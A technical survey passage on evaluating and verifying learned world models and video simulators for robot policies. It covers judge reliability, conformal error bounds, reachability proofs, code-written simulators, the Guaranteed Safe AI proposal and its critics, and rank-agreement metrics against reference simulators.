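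Kling, the best model, scored 8.82 but completed the task in only 61% of its videos. Objects deformed or changed size in 12% of the videos and passed through each other in 11%. Li and colleagues also compared their results with VBench, a benchmark of general video quality. The two benchmarks' win rates in pairwise comparisons of models had a correlation of 0.69 for the quality of single frames but only 0.28 for physics. This supports the earlier finding that good-looking video is weak evidence of correct behaviour.

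The ratings are noisy. When two voters' scores each implied a winner between two videos, they agreed 70% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. More voters would reduce the noise but could not correct errors that voters share. The voters scored each video against its instruction and the general criteria, not against a real run of the same actions, so a smooth, physically plausible lift could get full marks even if it would not have happened in reality. Showing people the real recording beside the generated video removes this weakness, but the evaluator then needs a real run to pair with each video.

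Using a model as the judge costs even less. Li and colleagues trained one with two billion parameters on their human labels and report an error 9.9% lower than GPT-4o's, but it still got about a quarter of individual questions wrong on average. Its mean score for each video generator was within 7% of the human score, partly because errors on single videos cancel out in an average. However, the judge scored 13 of the 14 generators higher than people did, so the errors don't cancel completely.

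*WFM-Eval* (Khose, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose judges can tell if a generated robot video shows a completed task. People labelled 468 clips from six datasets as successes or failures. The best judge, Kimi-K2.5, agreed with them on 74.4% of clips. Its F1 score, which falls when a judge labels failures as successes or misses real successes, was 69.5%. Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5-14B accepted too many videos, while Qwen2.5-VL rejected too many.

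Khose and colleagues found that combining the judges did not cancel these biases. In an extreme case, two judges might accept every video while a third rejects every video. A majority vote would then accept everything, and an average would give every video a score of two thirds, so neither method distinguishes lifts from misses. Leniency is especially harmful when the policy is weak. If a policy succeeds 10% of the time, a judge that accepts 95% of successes and 30% of failures will report a success rate of 36.5%.

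Khose and colleagues used a vision model to mark the position of each object in each frame. They compared these positions with a real recording of the task and flagged objects that appeared, vanished, drifted or jumped. The resulting error score runs from 0 to 1. Of five models, Cosmos Predict2 had the lowest error on a humanoid robot dataset (0.396) and the highest on a dataset of two-armed kitchen tasks (0.699). HunyuanVideo 1.5 ranked third on the humanoid data and first on the kitchen data. A ranking from one robot may therefore not hold for another.

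The models in this test received an image and an instruction, not the recorded commands. An object can therefore drift from its recorded path because the model generated a different but equally good way to do the task, which makes the comparison weaker than a true paired execution. Khose and colleagues also adapted two versions of Cosmos to control a simulated robot. Predict2, which had hallucinated fewer objects than Predict2.5 on the humanoid data, succeeded 95.45% of the time, while Predict2.5 succeeded 86.70% of the time. It is encouraging that the two rankings agree, but with only two models they would agree half the time by chance.

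### When the output is only pixels

Evaluators need human and model judges partly because few learned simulators report the state of the simulated world. Wang and colleagues audited 163 systems and found only six that do. They checked whether each system provides five things: information about the agent itself, sensor output, rewards and end-of-episode signals, the states of objects or physical parameters, and closed-loop interaction. They recorded "absent" and "unresolved" separately, so a few more systems may have an interface for reporting the world's state without describing it clearly.

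The gap comes from how these models work. A physics engine computes the position and speed of every object and then draws the picture from those numbers, so it can output them without extra computation. A video generator samples the picture directly and need not represent a fact such as "the fruit is in the gripper" in any form that people can read.

A checker then has to work out the state from the image, which adds errors of its own. Suppose that a simulator gets the outcome wrong in 30 of 1,000 rollouts, and that a vision model misreads 5% of outcomes, whether the rollout is correct or wrong. The vision model will flag about 28 of the 30 wrong rollouts, but also about 48 of the 970 correct ones. The measured error rate is then 7.7% instead of 3%, and most of the flagged rollouts are correct. With a more accurate simulator, an even larger share of the flags will be false.

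An image also omits some facts, such as an object's weight or a hidden point of contact, and asking better questions can't recover them. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) rests on the principle that people should be able to question a world model, and it supplies five to seven questions with known answers for each of 436 cases. But when the output is a video, a viewer still has to answer them by watching it.

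Even if a simulator's state were accessible, it could still be wrong. If the simulator wrongly showed a gripper grasping the fruit, its state could also list the fruit as held. That entry would be more precise than the picture, and a touch sensor on a real gripper could refute it, but someone would still have to run the real gripper.

### Predictions for actions nobody has tried

This leads to the central difficulty in verifying a learned simulator:

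1. A simulator is most useful for actions that nobody has carried out. If someone has already carried out the action, there is a recording to look at.
2. The strongest check compares a prediction with a real run of the same actions from the same starting point.
3. An action that nobody has carried out has no such run.
4. So the strongest check is missing for the predictions that matter most.
5. Accuracy on recorded actions does not fill the gap, because a model can fit every recording and still be wrong about the alternatives.
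6. So trust in the most useful predictions always rests on indirect evidence.

The argument depends mostly on the fifth premise, which holds whenever the recordings show only one action for each situation, as Xu and colleagues point out. The first premise is somewhat too strong, because developers also use simulators to produce thousands of variations on familiar actions cheaply, and the recordings are close enough to those variations to be informative.

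An engineer can check a simulator's predictions about untried actions by drawing a random sample of the actions that a new policy would choose, running them on the robot and comparing the results with the predictions. If the simulator gets 5 outcomes out of 100 wrong, its error rate for that policy is probably between 2% and 11%. This is the best check when it is possible, because it gives direct evidence about those actions. It takes robot time (100 two-minute runs take more than three hours, not counting the time to reset the table), and the estimate applies only to the policy and scenes in the sample. After more training the policy chooses different actions, so the engineer needs a new sample. Engineers also can't run actions that would injure someone, which are among the actions for which a simulator is most valuable.

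Another option is to test invariants, which are relations that must hold between predictions even if nobody knows the right prediction. If the arm receives no command, a fruit at rest should stay where it is. If a jug pours into a glass, the total amount of water should not change. Repainting the wall should not alter the path of the arm. These tests are easy to run and work for any action, including dangerous ones. But someone has to know which relations hold, and passing the tests is only weak evidence that the predictions are right. A simulator that predicts a successful lift after every attempted grasp, however badly aimed, would pass all three.

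The remaining option is to run the untried actions in a reference simulator. That covers any number of actions at no risk, but someone has to build each scene, and cloth, liquids and soft fruit are difficult to model. Errors can also add up. If the reference is right about 90% of outcomes and the learned simulator agrees with it on 90%, the learned simulator may be right about as few as 80%. And if the reference is accurate enough to judge the learned simulator on a task, the engineer could test the policy in the reference directly. The learned simulator is then worth using only if it is faster, produces more realistic images or handles scenes that nobody has modelled by hand, and the reference can't check it in those unmodelled scenes.

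The replies are stronger together. A reference simulator covers many actions, a sample of real runs shows how far to trust the reference, and invariants catch some errors that both miss. The evidence is still indirect for any action outside the sample, but it can be strong or weak. How far it extends to other actions depends on whether the world model has learned something that stays true when the actions change.

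### Whether right predictions show a right model

Accurate predictions would be better evidence about untried actions if they showed that a model had learned the rules of its environment. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used planetary orbits to test whether they do. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. On systems it had never seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. It could also continue an orbit accurately for a long time.

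Under Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained the model further to output this force. If the model had been using something like Newton's law to predict orbits, a small number of examples should have been enough, but its force predictions were poor. The researchers then searched for the formula that best described the predictions in each of five samples of solar systems, and found five different formulas. One of them, F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), doesn't include distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

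Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer relied on different rules of thumb for different parts of the data. But the force test is harder than it looks, because the force on a planet depends on its mass, and the training data contained little information about mass. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit around a much heavier sun, and the simulated planets did not attract one another.

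This objection doesn't apply to the results on the board game Othello, because the list of moves completely determines the board. The researchers trained networks to predict legal moves, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true board. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board to predict legal moves. Similarly, a robot simulator might learn enough about a grasp to continue typical recordings without learning what makes a grasp hold.

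A more direct approach is to test a model on questions that predictions along recorded paths don't answer. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, call these environment-level queries because the answers depend on the rules of the whole environment. One example is whether an agent can get from one situation to another. Two models could make the same predictions for every recorded run and still give different answers to this question.

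The AutumnBench benchmark has 43 small grid worlds with unfamiliar rules, such as simulated plant growth or simple games. A person or model first explores a world for as long as it likes, with no goal or reward. It then takes one of three tests: filling in hidden parts of the last frame of a sequence, noticing when one of the rules changes, or planning actions to reach a target. Each world is used with all three tests, which makes 129 tasks. Because each world is a short program, researchers can compute the right answer even for actions that nobody has tried.

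Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five leading models of 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better in every world and on every type of task. They also explored differently. Resetting the world and waiting to see what happens each made up about 12.5% of people's distinct actions, but together they made up less than 7% of any model's. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. People seemed to use resets to repeat an experiment, since they often replayed similar actions afterwards.

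The size of the gap is uncertain. The "human" score for each problem is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, so it reflects a good attempt rather than a typical one, while each model had only one attempt. Newer models may also have narrowed the gap. The test method should remain useful for longer than the scores because it separates knowing the rules from predicting the next frame.

A single accuracy figure can hide the same difference. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a claim that is false in a fully specified reference world. It tests language models with questions about grid worlds, chess positions and computer terminals, and scores the answers automatically. In the grid worlds, GPT-5.5 was wrong on 5.0% of questions overall. It was wrong on 0.4% of questions about what it could currently observe, but on 25.3% of those about causes and the results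 of actions, which are the questions a simulator exists to answer. In both chess and the terminal, the same model was wrong on about 1% of causal questions.

In the terminal tests, GPT-5.5 did worst when the correct answer was that the available evidence was insufficient. It gave a definite answer anyway in 23.1% of those cases. These tests measure a language model's statements about a world, not rollouts, but video simulators have a similar problem. They always produce a picture, so their uncertainty can show up only as different outcomes from different seeds.

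A reasonable objection is that how a simulator reaches its predictions doesn't matter if they are right wherever people use it. Kepler predicted the planets' positions with ellipses before anyone knew the law of gravity, and an astronomer who wanted only next month's positions needed nothing more. Knowing the right law isn't enough either, because Newton's equations give wrong orbits if the masses are wrong. On this view, an engineer who wants to count successful grasps in one factory should test the model's counts and ignore how it arrives at them.

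This objection holds for a fixed policy in familiar scenes, where a sample of paired runs can show directly whether the predictions are good enough. But relying on such a sample requires declaring the range of use (the operating envelope) in advance and keeping the simulator inside it. That is difficult when the simulator is used to train a policy or search for plans, because both tend to lead to actions outside the recordings. Kepler's ellipses, for example, describe the orbits of planets but don't predict the path of a spacecraft that fires its engine halfway through its flight.

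## Error bounds, formal proofs and simulators written as programs

A sample of paired runs shows how often a simulator was wrong, but an engineer usually wants to know how large its error could be on the next run. Conformal prediction uses recorded errors to bound the next one, assuming that the next rollout comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones. Formal verification can prove that a policy never fails inside a model, but the proof applies to reality only as far as the model matches it. A simulator written as a program follows its stated rules exactly, so its accuracy depends on whether those rules are correct.

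### A bound from 99 rollouts

Conformal prediction starts with a set of calibration rollouts that played no part in training, each with a paired execution. For each rollout, the engineer reduces the difference between prediction and reality to one number, such as the largest distance between the predicted and real positions of the fruit at any step. She then sorts the n errors from smallest to largest. If she accepts a failure rate of α, the bound is the k-th smallest error, where

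k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 rollouts and a failure rate of 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 18 mm, the error on a new rollout will be at most 18 mm with probability at least 90%.

The proof works by ranking the new rollout's error together with the 99 calibration errors, from 1 (smallest) to 100. If nothing distinguishes the new rollout from the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any of these ranks. It exceeds the 90th smallest calibration error only if it ranks 91st or higher, which happens at most 10 times in 100. The proof requires no assumptions about the network or the distribution of its errors, so it works for any simulator, though a bad simulator gets a large bound. With too few rollouts, the bound is useless. For eight rollouts, k would be nine, and the bound is infinite because there is no ninth error.

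The 90% is an average over possible sets of 99 rollouts. Each set would give a different bound, and the share of future errors within the bound typically varies by about three percentage points. The 90% is also an average over situations. In the earlier example, 99% of an operator's grasps were centred and 1% were off-centre. A bound that held for 90.5% of the centred grasps and only 40% of the off-centre ones would still hold for 90% overall.

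### What a new policy does to the bound

The counting argument requires the calibration and test rollouts to be exchangeable, meaning their errors are equally likely in any order. A new policy breaks this condition. If it closes the gripper off-centre in 60% of its attempts, the same bound holds for only about 60% of its grasps (0.4 × 90.5% + 0.6 × 40%), even though the simulator hasn't changed. This drop doesn't show up in the calibration data.

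Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, measured this effect on a released version of DINO-WM, using 192 single-step transitions from 15 recordings of a real Franka robot arm. They compared the model's prediction with the encoding of the next real frame. They calibrated the bound on a sample of mostly small arm movements and tested it on a sample of mostly large ones, on which the model makes bigger errors. The table shows how often a bound meant to hold 90% of the time actually held as the two samples became less alike.

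| Total variation distance between samples | Ordinary bound | Reweighted bound | Effective number of calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% | 90.3% | 500 |
| 0.25 | 81.6% | 90.6% | 366 |
| 0.46 | 69.0% | 91.8% | 175 |
| 0.64 | 55.0% | 90.9% | 73 |

The reweighted bound gives each calibration error the kind of weight used in off-policy evaluation, with an extra factor for the states. For a state s and an action a, the weight is

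w(s, a) = [d_new(s) / d_old(s)] × [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)]

where d is how often each policy visits the state and π is how often it chooses the action there. To estimate w, Mittal and Gupta trained a classifier to tell the two samples apart. If the samples are the same size and the classifier gives a probability η that a case came from the new one, the weight is η/(1 − η). The classifier needs the new policy's states and actions but not their outcomes.

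The test was easy for the classifier because its input was the same measure of movement size used to create the shift. It also covered only single steps. In a rollout the action ratios multiply, so if the new policy is twice as likely to choose each of ten actions, the weight is 1,024 before any correction for the states. A few calibration rollouts would then determine the bound. Capping the weights at five let more cases influence the bound, but at the largest shift it held only 83.8% of the time.

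Engineers can also prepare for a shift without knowing what it will be. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses robust conformal prediction, which keeps the guarantee for every test distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration data. The simplest version measures distance by total variation. To allow for a shift of 0.05, the engineer takes the 95th smallest of the 99 errors instead of the 90th. But no finite bound can guarantee 90% against every shift larger than 0.10, and the shifts in the table reach 0.64. The engineer also has to choose the distance, and the calibration data can't show how different the next policy will be.

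### Ensembles and refusing to answer

An ensemble is a group of simulators trained separately, usually from different random starting weights or on different samples of the data. Given the same history and action, the simulators tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. This disagreement between models differs from inter-seed variance, which compares repeated predictions from one model. Ensembles have long been used in robot control, and according to the safety survey by Wang and colleagues, they help controllers learn from less data.

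Disagreement between simulators gives a separate warning for each prediction, which the basic conformal bound does not. But it comes with no guarantee. A spread of 4 mm does not mean the error is below 4 mm, because five simulators trained on the same successful demonstrations could all show the same phantom grasp. Training five video models also takes about five times as much compute as training one.

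The engineer can combine the two methods by dividing each calibration error by the ensemble's spread on that rollout and applying the conformal procedure to the ratios. If the 90th smallest ratio is 2.5, a new rollout with a spread of 4 mm gets a bound of 10 mm, and one with a spread of 40 mm gets a bound of 100 mm. The guarantee still depends on exchangeability, but the bound is wider where the ensemble's predictions differ more.

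Either method can determine when a simulator should withhold a prediction. If the task tolerates an error of 20 mm, the simulator returns a prediction when the bound is below 20 mm and no answer otherwise. The bound must vary between rollouts, since with a fixed bound the simulator would return predictions for all of them or none. A threshold on ensemble disagreement works the same way, and a threshold on the warning signals inside a video model would too.

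Conformal prediction can also set the threshold for refusing. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) calibrates a score for unfamiliar states using only familiar ones. This limits how often the system wrongly rejects a familiar state, to 5% for example, but does not guarantee that it will catch an unfamiliar one. A system that gave every state a low score would meet the 5% limit without ever refusing.

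After a refusal, a planner can discard the action or stop and take a new picture, and a training run can end the rollout before the policy learns from it. In testing, however, refusals leave the policy's success rate uncertain. Suppose a simulator refuses 30 of 100 rollouts and predicts success in 63 of the other 70. Even if all 70 predictions are right, the policy's success rate over the 100 could be anywhere from 63% to 93%. Reporting 90% (63 of 70) would assume that the refused cases were no harder than the rest, although the simulator refused them because they looked difficult.

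Refusals can also make the error bound less reliable. If a bound fails on 10 of 100 rollouts, it holds for 90% of them. But if the simulator answers only 70 of the 100 and all ten failures are among those, the bound holds for only 86% of the answers. The engineer can fix this by choosing the refusal rule first and then calibrating the bound on a separate set of rollouts that the rule accepts.

### Proofs about a controller that uses a camera

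Conformal prediction allows some failures. A proof can cover every starting point in a region, but only if someone has described the system mathematically. For a robot that steers by camera, the equations of motion may be known, but nobody has an equation for the picture the camera will take.

In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) replaced the camera with a small neural network. It takes the state of the system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and generates a greyscale 96 × 96 image. The controller, another network, computes a force from the image, and known equations give the next state. Because only the camera is learned, this simulator is much easier to analyse than one that also learns the physics. Geng and colleagues trained the image network on 10,000 pairs of states and images, penalizing it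 both for wrong pixels and for images that changed the controller's output.

They then used reachability analysis, which follows a whole set of states at once:

1. Start with a small box of states, such as every angle between 0.81 and 0.82 radians.
2. Compute a set that contains every image the network could draw for those states.
3. Compute a set that contains every force the controller could choose after seeing those images.
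4. Use the equations of motion to compute a set that contains every possible next state.
5. Repeat for 20 steps and check whether the final set lies entirely inside the goal.

If it does, the controller reaches the goal from every state in the box, including states that nobody has tested. If it does not, the controller may still succeed, because the computed sets are larger than the true ones. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, treating the two x's in x − x as separate quantities gives a range from −1 to 1, although the answer is always zero. Small excesses like this build up over 20 steps.

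Earlier work used image generators that take random noise as well as the state. A proof then has to cover every allowed value of the noise, which can make the sets of images and states too large to prove anything. Geng and colleagues' network has no noise input, so it produces exactly one image for each state.

They used conformal prediction to carry the result over to the real system. They ran the system twice from each random starting state, once with the real camera and once with the network, and recorded the largest distance between the two paths at any step. The conformal bound Δ on this distance holds for 95% of starts. They widened the final set by Δ and checked again whether it fitted inside the goal.

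| | CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | MountainCar (drive up a hill) | Pendulum (swing it upright) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful boxes certified inside the model | 85% | 96% | 93% |
| Δ, the 95% bound on the difference between paths | 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.049 |
| Successful boxes certified after widening by Δ | 13% | 94% | 65% |

These percentages are the paper's recall scores. The paper describes them inconsistently, but only this reading fits the way they fall as the sets grow. In a check of 100 starting states per box, none of the boxes certified by the method failed.

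Carrying the guarantee over weakened it only slightly for MountainCar but left almost nothing of it for CartPole. CartPole's goal is to keep the pole within 12 degrees (0.21 radians) of upright, and Δ takes up nearly half of that margin. Geng and colleagues explain that small errors grow quickly in CartPole, so even an accurate model has a large Δ. The same error growth limits long rollouts.

The guarantee is also only that Δ holds for 95% of starts over the whole starting region, not for 95% within each box. In CartPole, the certified boxes cover at most 13% of the region. If the starts are spread evenly, the 5% where Δ fails could all lie in certified boxes and make up more than a third of the starts there. The "real" systems are standard computer benchmarks, and the "real" camera is the benchmark's own drawing routine. A later version of the paper claims certificates only inside the model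 and leaves transfer to the real system for future work.

That version tests a better way to split the starting region into boxes. After 800 seconds, it left 8% of the region undecided for a four-dimensional CartPole problem and 56% for a four-dimensional braking problem. The camera network and the controller caused, on average, 67% to 78% of the excess size of the computed sets, depending on the benchmark.

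Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, object that a model with one image per state leaves out the variation in lighting and weather that makes cameras hard to reason about. Their network takes a few extra inputs, each representing a physical quantity, such as brightness, within a stated range. A proof then covers every combination of conditions within those ranges, but not conditions left out of the inputs, such as a wet lens.

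The method of Akinwande and colleagues first searches each box for a failure, which takes little computation, and tries to prove safety only if it finds none. To keep the sets small, it analyses several steps together and also works backward from the unsafe states. On an emergency-braking problem with an older image generator, it either proved safety or found a crash in every part of the starting region, where the best earlier method had left 38% undecided. On a colour version of the problem, which nobody had verified before, it decided over 80% of the region, a figure that again includes boxes where it found a crash. The network learned from simulated camera images, and Akinwande and colleagues state that the guarantee holds for a real system only to the extent that the model is faithful.

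These networks are tiny compared with the video generators in earlier sections. The layer sizes that Geng and colleagues list imply about 31,000 parameters, while Cosmos 3 has 16 billion. Their proofs also rely on known equations of motion, which nobody has for a towel or a soft fruit in a gripper.

### Rules written as code

If people can state the rules of an environment, they can write the simulator as a program instead of learning its dynamics. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* tests OpenWorld, a system in which a language model writes the program from a person's plain-language description of the state, actions and rules. The person also gives invariants, which are conditions that must always hold, such as a queue never having a negative length. The system accepts the program if it has the right form and runs on a set of test cases without breaking an invariant. A second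 language model can also check the program against the rules.

"Verified" therefore means that the program passed these tests, not that anyone proved it correct. The checks accepted every program written by a small model with three billion parameters, although none of those programs got every case right.

OpenWorld compared the programs with hand-written versions of three simple worlds: a software team's backlog, a shared orchard and a hospital queue. Programs written by a language model with seven billion parameters matched the correct state at every step of all 24 rollouts of 20 steps. When the same model predicted each next state directly, it made at least one error in every rollout. The programs ran about 15,000 steps per second, while direct prediction took three seconds per step. But the 24 rollouts came from only three programs, so they are weaker evidence about how accurate a new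 program would be than rollouts from 24 different programs.

In the software world, a planner that looked ahead with the program scored 7.5, the same as one that used the true rules. A simple rule with no lookahead scored 5.0, random actions scored 3.8, and a planner that used the language model's own predictions scored 0.0. That last planner looked only two steps ahead instead of three, and some of its predictions were unreadable, so false predictions aren't the only reason for its zero.

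The programs had an advantage because the team gave the program writer the rules, while a learned model has to infer them. To remove this advantage, the team gave each method only 1,000 recorded transitions from the software world and tested it on normal numbers and on numbers ten times as large.

| Method | Information | Correct at normal scale | Correct at ten times the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
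| Program | Stated rules | 100% | 100% |
| Program | Recordings only | 43% | 43% |
| Small neural network | Recordings only | 40% | 0% |
| Copying the most similar recording | Recordings only | 17% | 0% |

When the rules weren't supplied, the program was barely better than the neural network at normal scale. It kept its accuracy on larger numbers because a rule such as "add one bug for every four units of debt" works at any size. Writing the simulator as code therefore helps with unfamiliar conditions, but most of the perfect score came from supplying the rules.

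A larger language model did not close the gap. The recordings came from random actions, which seldom built up enough debt to show how debt causes bugs. In a follow-up test with 108 candidate rules, choosing actions that would tell the candidates apart identified all five hidden rules, after 11 transitions on average, while random actions never identified two of them. The coverage problem therefore also affects programs learned from recordings.

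All of this evidence comes from a company's team testing its own system, and none of the learned models was a modern video or latent-dynamics model. The method's accuracy also fell as the number of interacting rules grew, from 100% with four rules to 53% with eight and 15% with 16. The team says the approach suits only cases where people can write the state down as numbers and labels, and leaves images to learned models.

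### When the stated law is wrong

A program can match its declared law perfectly while the law misdescribes the world. Suppose a program predicts that a two-fingered gripper will hold a fruit whenever

2μF ≥ mg

where F is the force of each finger, μ is the friction between finger and peel, m is the fruit's mass and g is gravity. For a 200-gram fruit with μ = 0.5, the gripper needs about 2 newtons per finger. If the peel is wet and μ is really 0.2, it needs about 4.9. At 3 newtons, the program will predict a successful lift every time, and the wet fruit will slip every time. Comparing the program with its law will never reveal this, because the program applies the law correctly.

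The OpenWorld team accepts this point, calling a world with subtly wrong rules "a confidently-wrong teacher". They measured the harm by training a language model on diagnoses from simulated patients. With correct labels, the model diagnosed 35% of new cases correctly. When every training label was wrong, it got 19%, less than the 23% it could have got from knowing only how common each disease was.

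As a second check, the system can compare several programs written from the same rules. In a test with 30 programs, disagreement with the majority identified every error without a false alarm. But the programs form an ensemble and, as in other ensembles, they can all share an error. If the rules are ambiguous and every program implements the same misreading, or if the rules give the wrong friction, the programs will agree on a false prediction.

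The best reply to the objection is that people can find an error in a stated law more easily than one spread over billions of network weights. Wang and colleagues draw a related distinction between a physics simulator, which may state the conditions under which its equations hold, and a learned one, which depends on assumptions about its data and how well it generalizes. Anyone who reads the gripper formula can see that it depends on μ, measure μ on a wet peel and correct the number. This is an advantage, but it requires measuring the world, which is validation. It also works only for assumptions that appear in the formula. The formula has no term for deformation, so no correction to μ would make it predict that a ripe peach will tear.

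### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general scheme for making safety claims of this kind. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The claim can be probabilistic, for example that a robot arm has less than a one-in-a-million chance per hour of hitting a person.

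Geng and colleagues' CartPole test has the same form on a small scale. The drawing network and the equations of motion are the world model, the 12-degree limit is the specification, and reachability analysis is the verifier. The claim needs all three. There is nothing to prove without a specification, and a proof that lacks a world model can cover only the controller's outputs, not whether the pole falls.

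The proposal covers a wide range of world models, but it ranks black-box learned simulators near the bottom, well below models that experts can read and audit. A video generator that nobody can inspect would therefore support only a weak claim, however good the verifier is.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that the scheme can't deliver strong guarantees about the physical world, because a proof is about symbols and someone has to show that the symbols describe reality. He thinks the AI threats people worry about most are too complex to model well enough, and that even with a good model, nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail. The wet fruit is a small example of the same problem. An AI system that deals with people would need a model of how they respond, and there is no equivalent of the gripper formula for that.

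Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needs only the detail that the specification requires. A proof that a robot arm stays inside its cage, for example, needs no model of fruit. They also argue that a model can allow for what its builders don't know by covering a range of possibilities instead of one best guess. They add that AI systems could do much of the work of writing models and proofs. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so people would not have to trust the AI that wrote it.

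The reply about detail is convincing for tasks like the cage, where engineers can isolate what matters. Allowing for ignorance is sound in principle, but it can leave very little that can be proved, as the CartPole result shows. The argument about AI assistance answers concerns about proof and programming better than it answers Dickson's main objection, since an AI that writes a world model still needs measurements to show that the model is right.

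Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed the idea with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple launched. It aims to have AI systems help produce formal models and proofs for uses such as running electricity grids. The braking study by Akinwande and colleagues, one of whom (Barrett) also signed the 2024 proposal, is an example of what related research could do by September 2026. It verified one controller for one manoeuvre, using simulated images and known equations of motion, and left part of the colour version undecided. OpenWorld shows that a language model can write a small world model from stated rules, but without a proof or camera input. Neither result is close to a guarantee for a robot handling unfamiliar objects in a home kitchen.

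## Whether the simulator ranks policies as reality does

Hardly any learned simulator comes with a proof, so developers mostly rely on a simpler test, running several policies in both the simulator and a reference environment and comparing the success rates. The reference may be a real robot or a hand-built simulator, which has errors of its own.

### Four measures of agreement

Let Rᵢ be the success rate of policy i in the reference environment and Sᵢ its rate in the learned simulator, with averages R̄ and S̄ over n policies. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation:

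r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² · Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

The Pearson correlation equals 1 when the pairs of rates lie on a rising straight line, however steep or shallow. The Spearman correlation, ρ, applies the same formula to the policies' ranks instead of their rates, so it equals 1 whenever the simulator puts the policies in the same order as reality does.

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) also concerns order, but it gives more weight to mistakes between policies that really differ:

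MMRV = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · vᵢⱼ

Here vᵢⱼ is 1 if the two environments put policies i and j in different orders, and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the largest real difference that the simulator gets backwards, then averages these differences over the policies. Zero is the best value. The mean absolute error is the average of |Rᵢ − Sᵢ|, and it is the only one of the four that depends on whether the rates themselves are right.

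| Reference rates | Simulated rates | Pearson | Spearman | MMRV | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80% | 50, 60, 70, 80% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 15 points |
| 20, 40, 60, 80% | 20, 40, 80, 60% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 10 points |
| 20, 40, 79, 81% | 20, 40, 81, 79% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 1 point |

In the first row, an engineer using the simulator would pick the best policy, but she would also believe that the worst policy succeeds 50% of the time when it really succeeds 20% of the time. She could correct the simulated rates if she knew the line they lie on (here S = 40 + R/2), but finding the line takes reference runs, and the next policy may not lie on it. The last two rows have the same Spearman correlation, although the mistake in the last row would lower the success rate of the policy she picks by only two percentage points.

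### Agreement with hand-built simulators

Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *WorldGym*, built one of the first video simulators for testing robot policies. The first version of the paper checked it against LIBERO, a hand-built simulator of tabletop tasks. They tested OpenVLA, a policy whose runs supplied part of the video simulator's training data, and worse policies made by adding random noise to OpenVLA's actions. GPT-4o judged the generated videos.

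| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in WorldGym |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Long | 47% | 16% |
| OpenVLA with noise of 0.1, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| OpenVLA with noise of 0.2, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| OpenVLA with noise of 0.5, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

As Quevedo and colleagues point out, WorldGym kept the right order among the four groups of tasks and among the three noisy policies, but the order breaks down when the policy without noise is compared with the least noisy of the other three. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the policy without noise succeeded 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% in WorldGym. The least noisy of the others succeeded 9% of the time in LIBERO and 50% in WorldGym. The standard error on that 50% is 15 points, so the noisy policy's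 higher score there may be due to chance, but WorldGym clearly failed to separate a policy that usually works from one that almost never does. The coverage gap is the likely reason, since the noisy actions were unlike those in the training data.

Davies and colleagues got a much better result for PrimeSim, again with LIBERO as the reference. They ran eight policies from the same 300 starting states in both environments. Success rates in LIBERO ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%, and PrimeSim ranked all eight policies in the same order as LIBERO. The Pearson correlation was 0.99, the mean absolute error was 2.8 percentage points and the largest error was 7.0 percentage points.

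They also tested a publicly released video model already fine-tuned on LIBERO. Its Pearson correlation was 0.91 and its Spearman correlation was 0.90, but it did badly on the best policies, which matter most. The top three succeeded 79%, 82% and 85% of the time in LIBERO, while the video model estimated about 67%, 69% and 67%, placing the best policy last by a small margin. For these three alone, the Pearson correlation is about −0.1.

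A high correlation is therefore easy to get when some policies are much better than others, but it is much less useful to a developer choosing between the last few checkpoints of a training run. PrimeSim ordered the top three policies correctly. But with 300 runs per policy, LIBERO's own success rates are uncertain by about four percentage points either way, so a different set of starting states might have changed the correct order. All eight policies were also variants of one model (OpenVLA-OFT), tested on ten closely related tasks, and the program that judged success had been trained on images of those tasks.

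WorldArena, a benchmark of learned simulators, uses another hand-built reference, RoboTwin. According to *BWM* (2026), evaluators average each policy's results over all tasks in the learned simulator and in RoboTwin, then compute the Pearson correlation between the two sets of averages. With five policies, the correlations ranged from 0.483 to 0.986 across the simulators compared.

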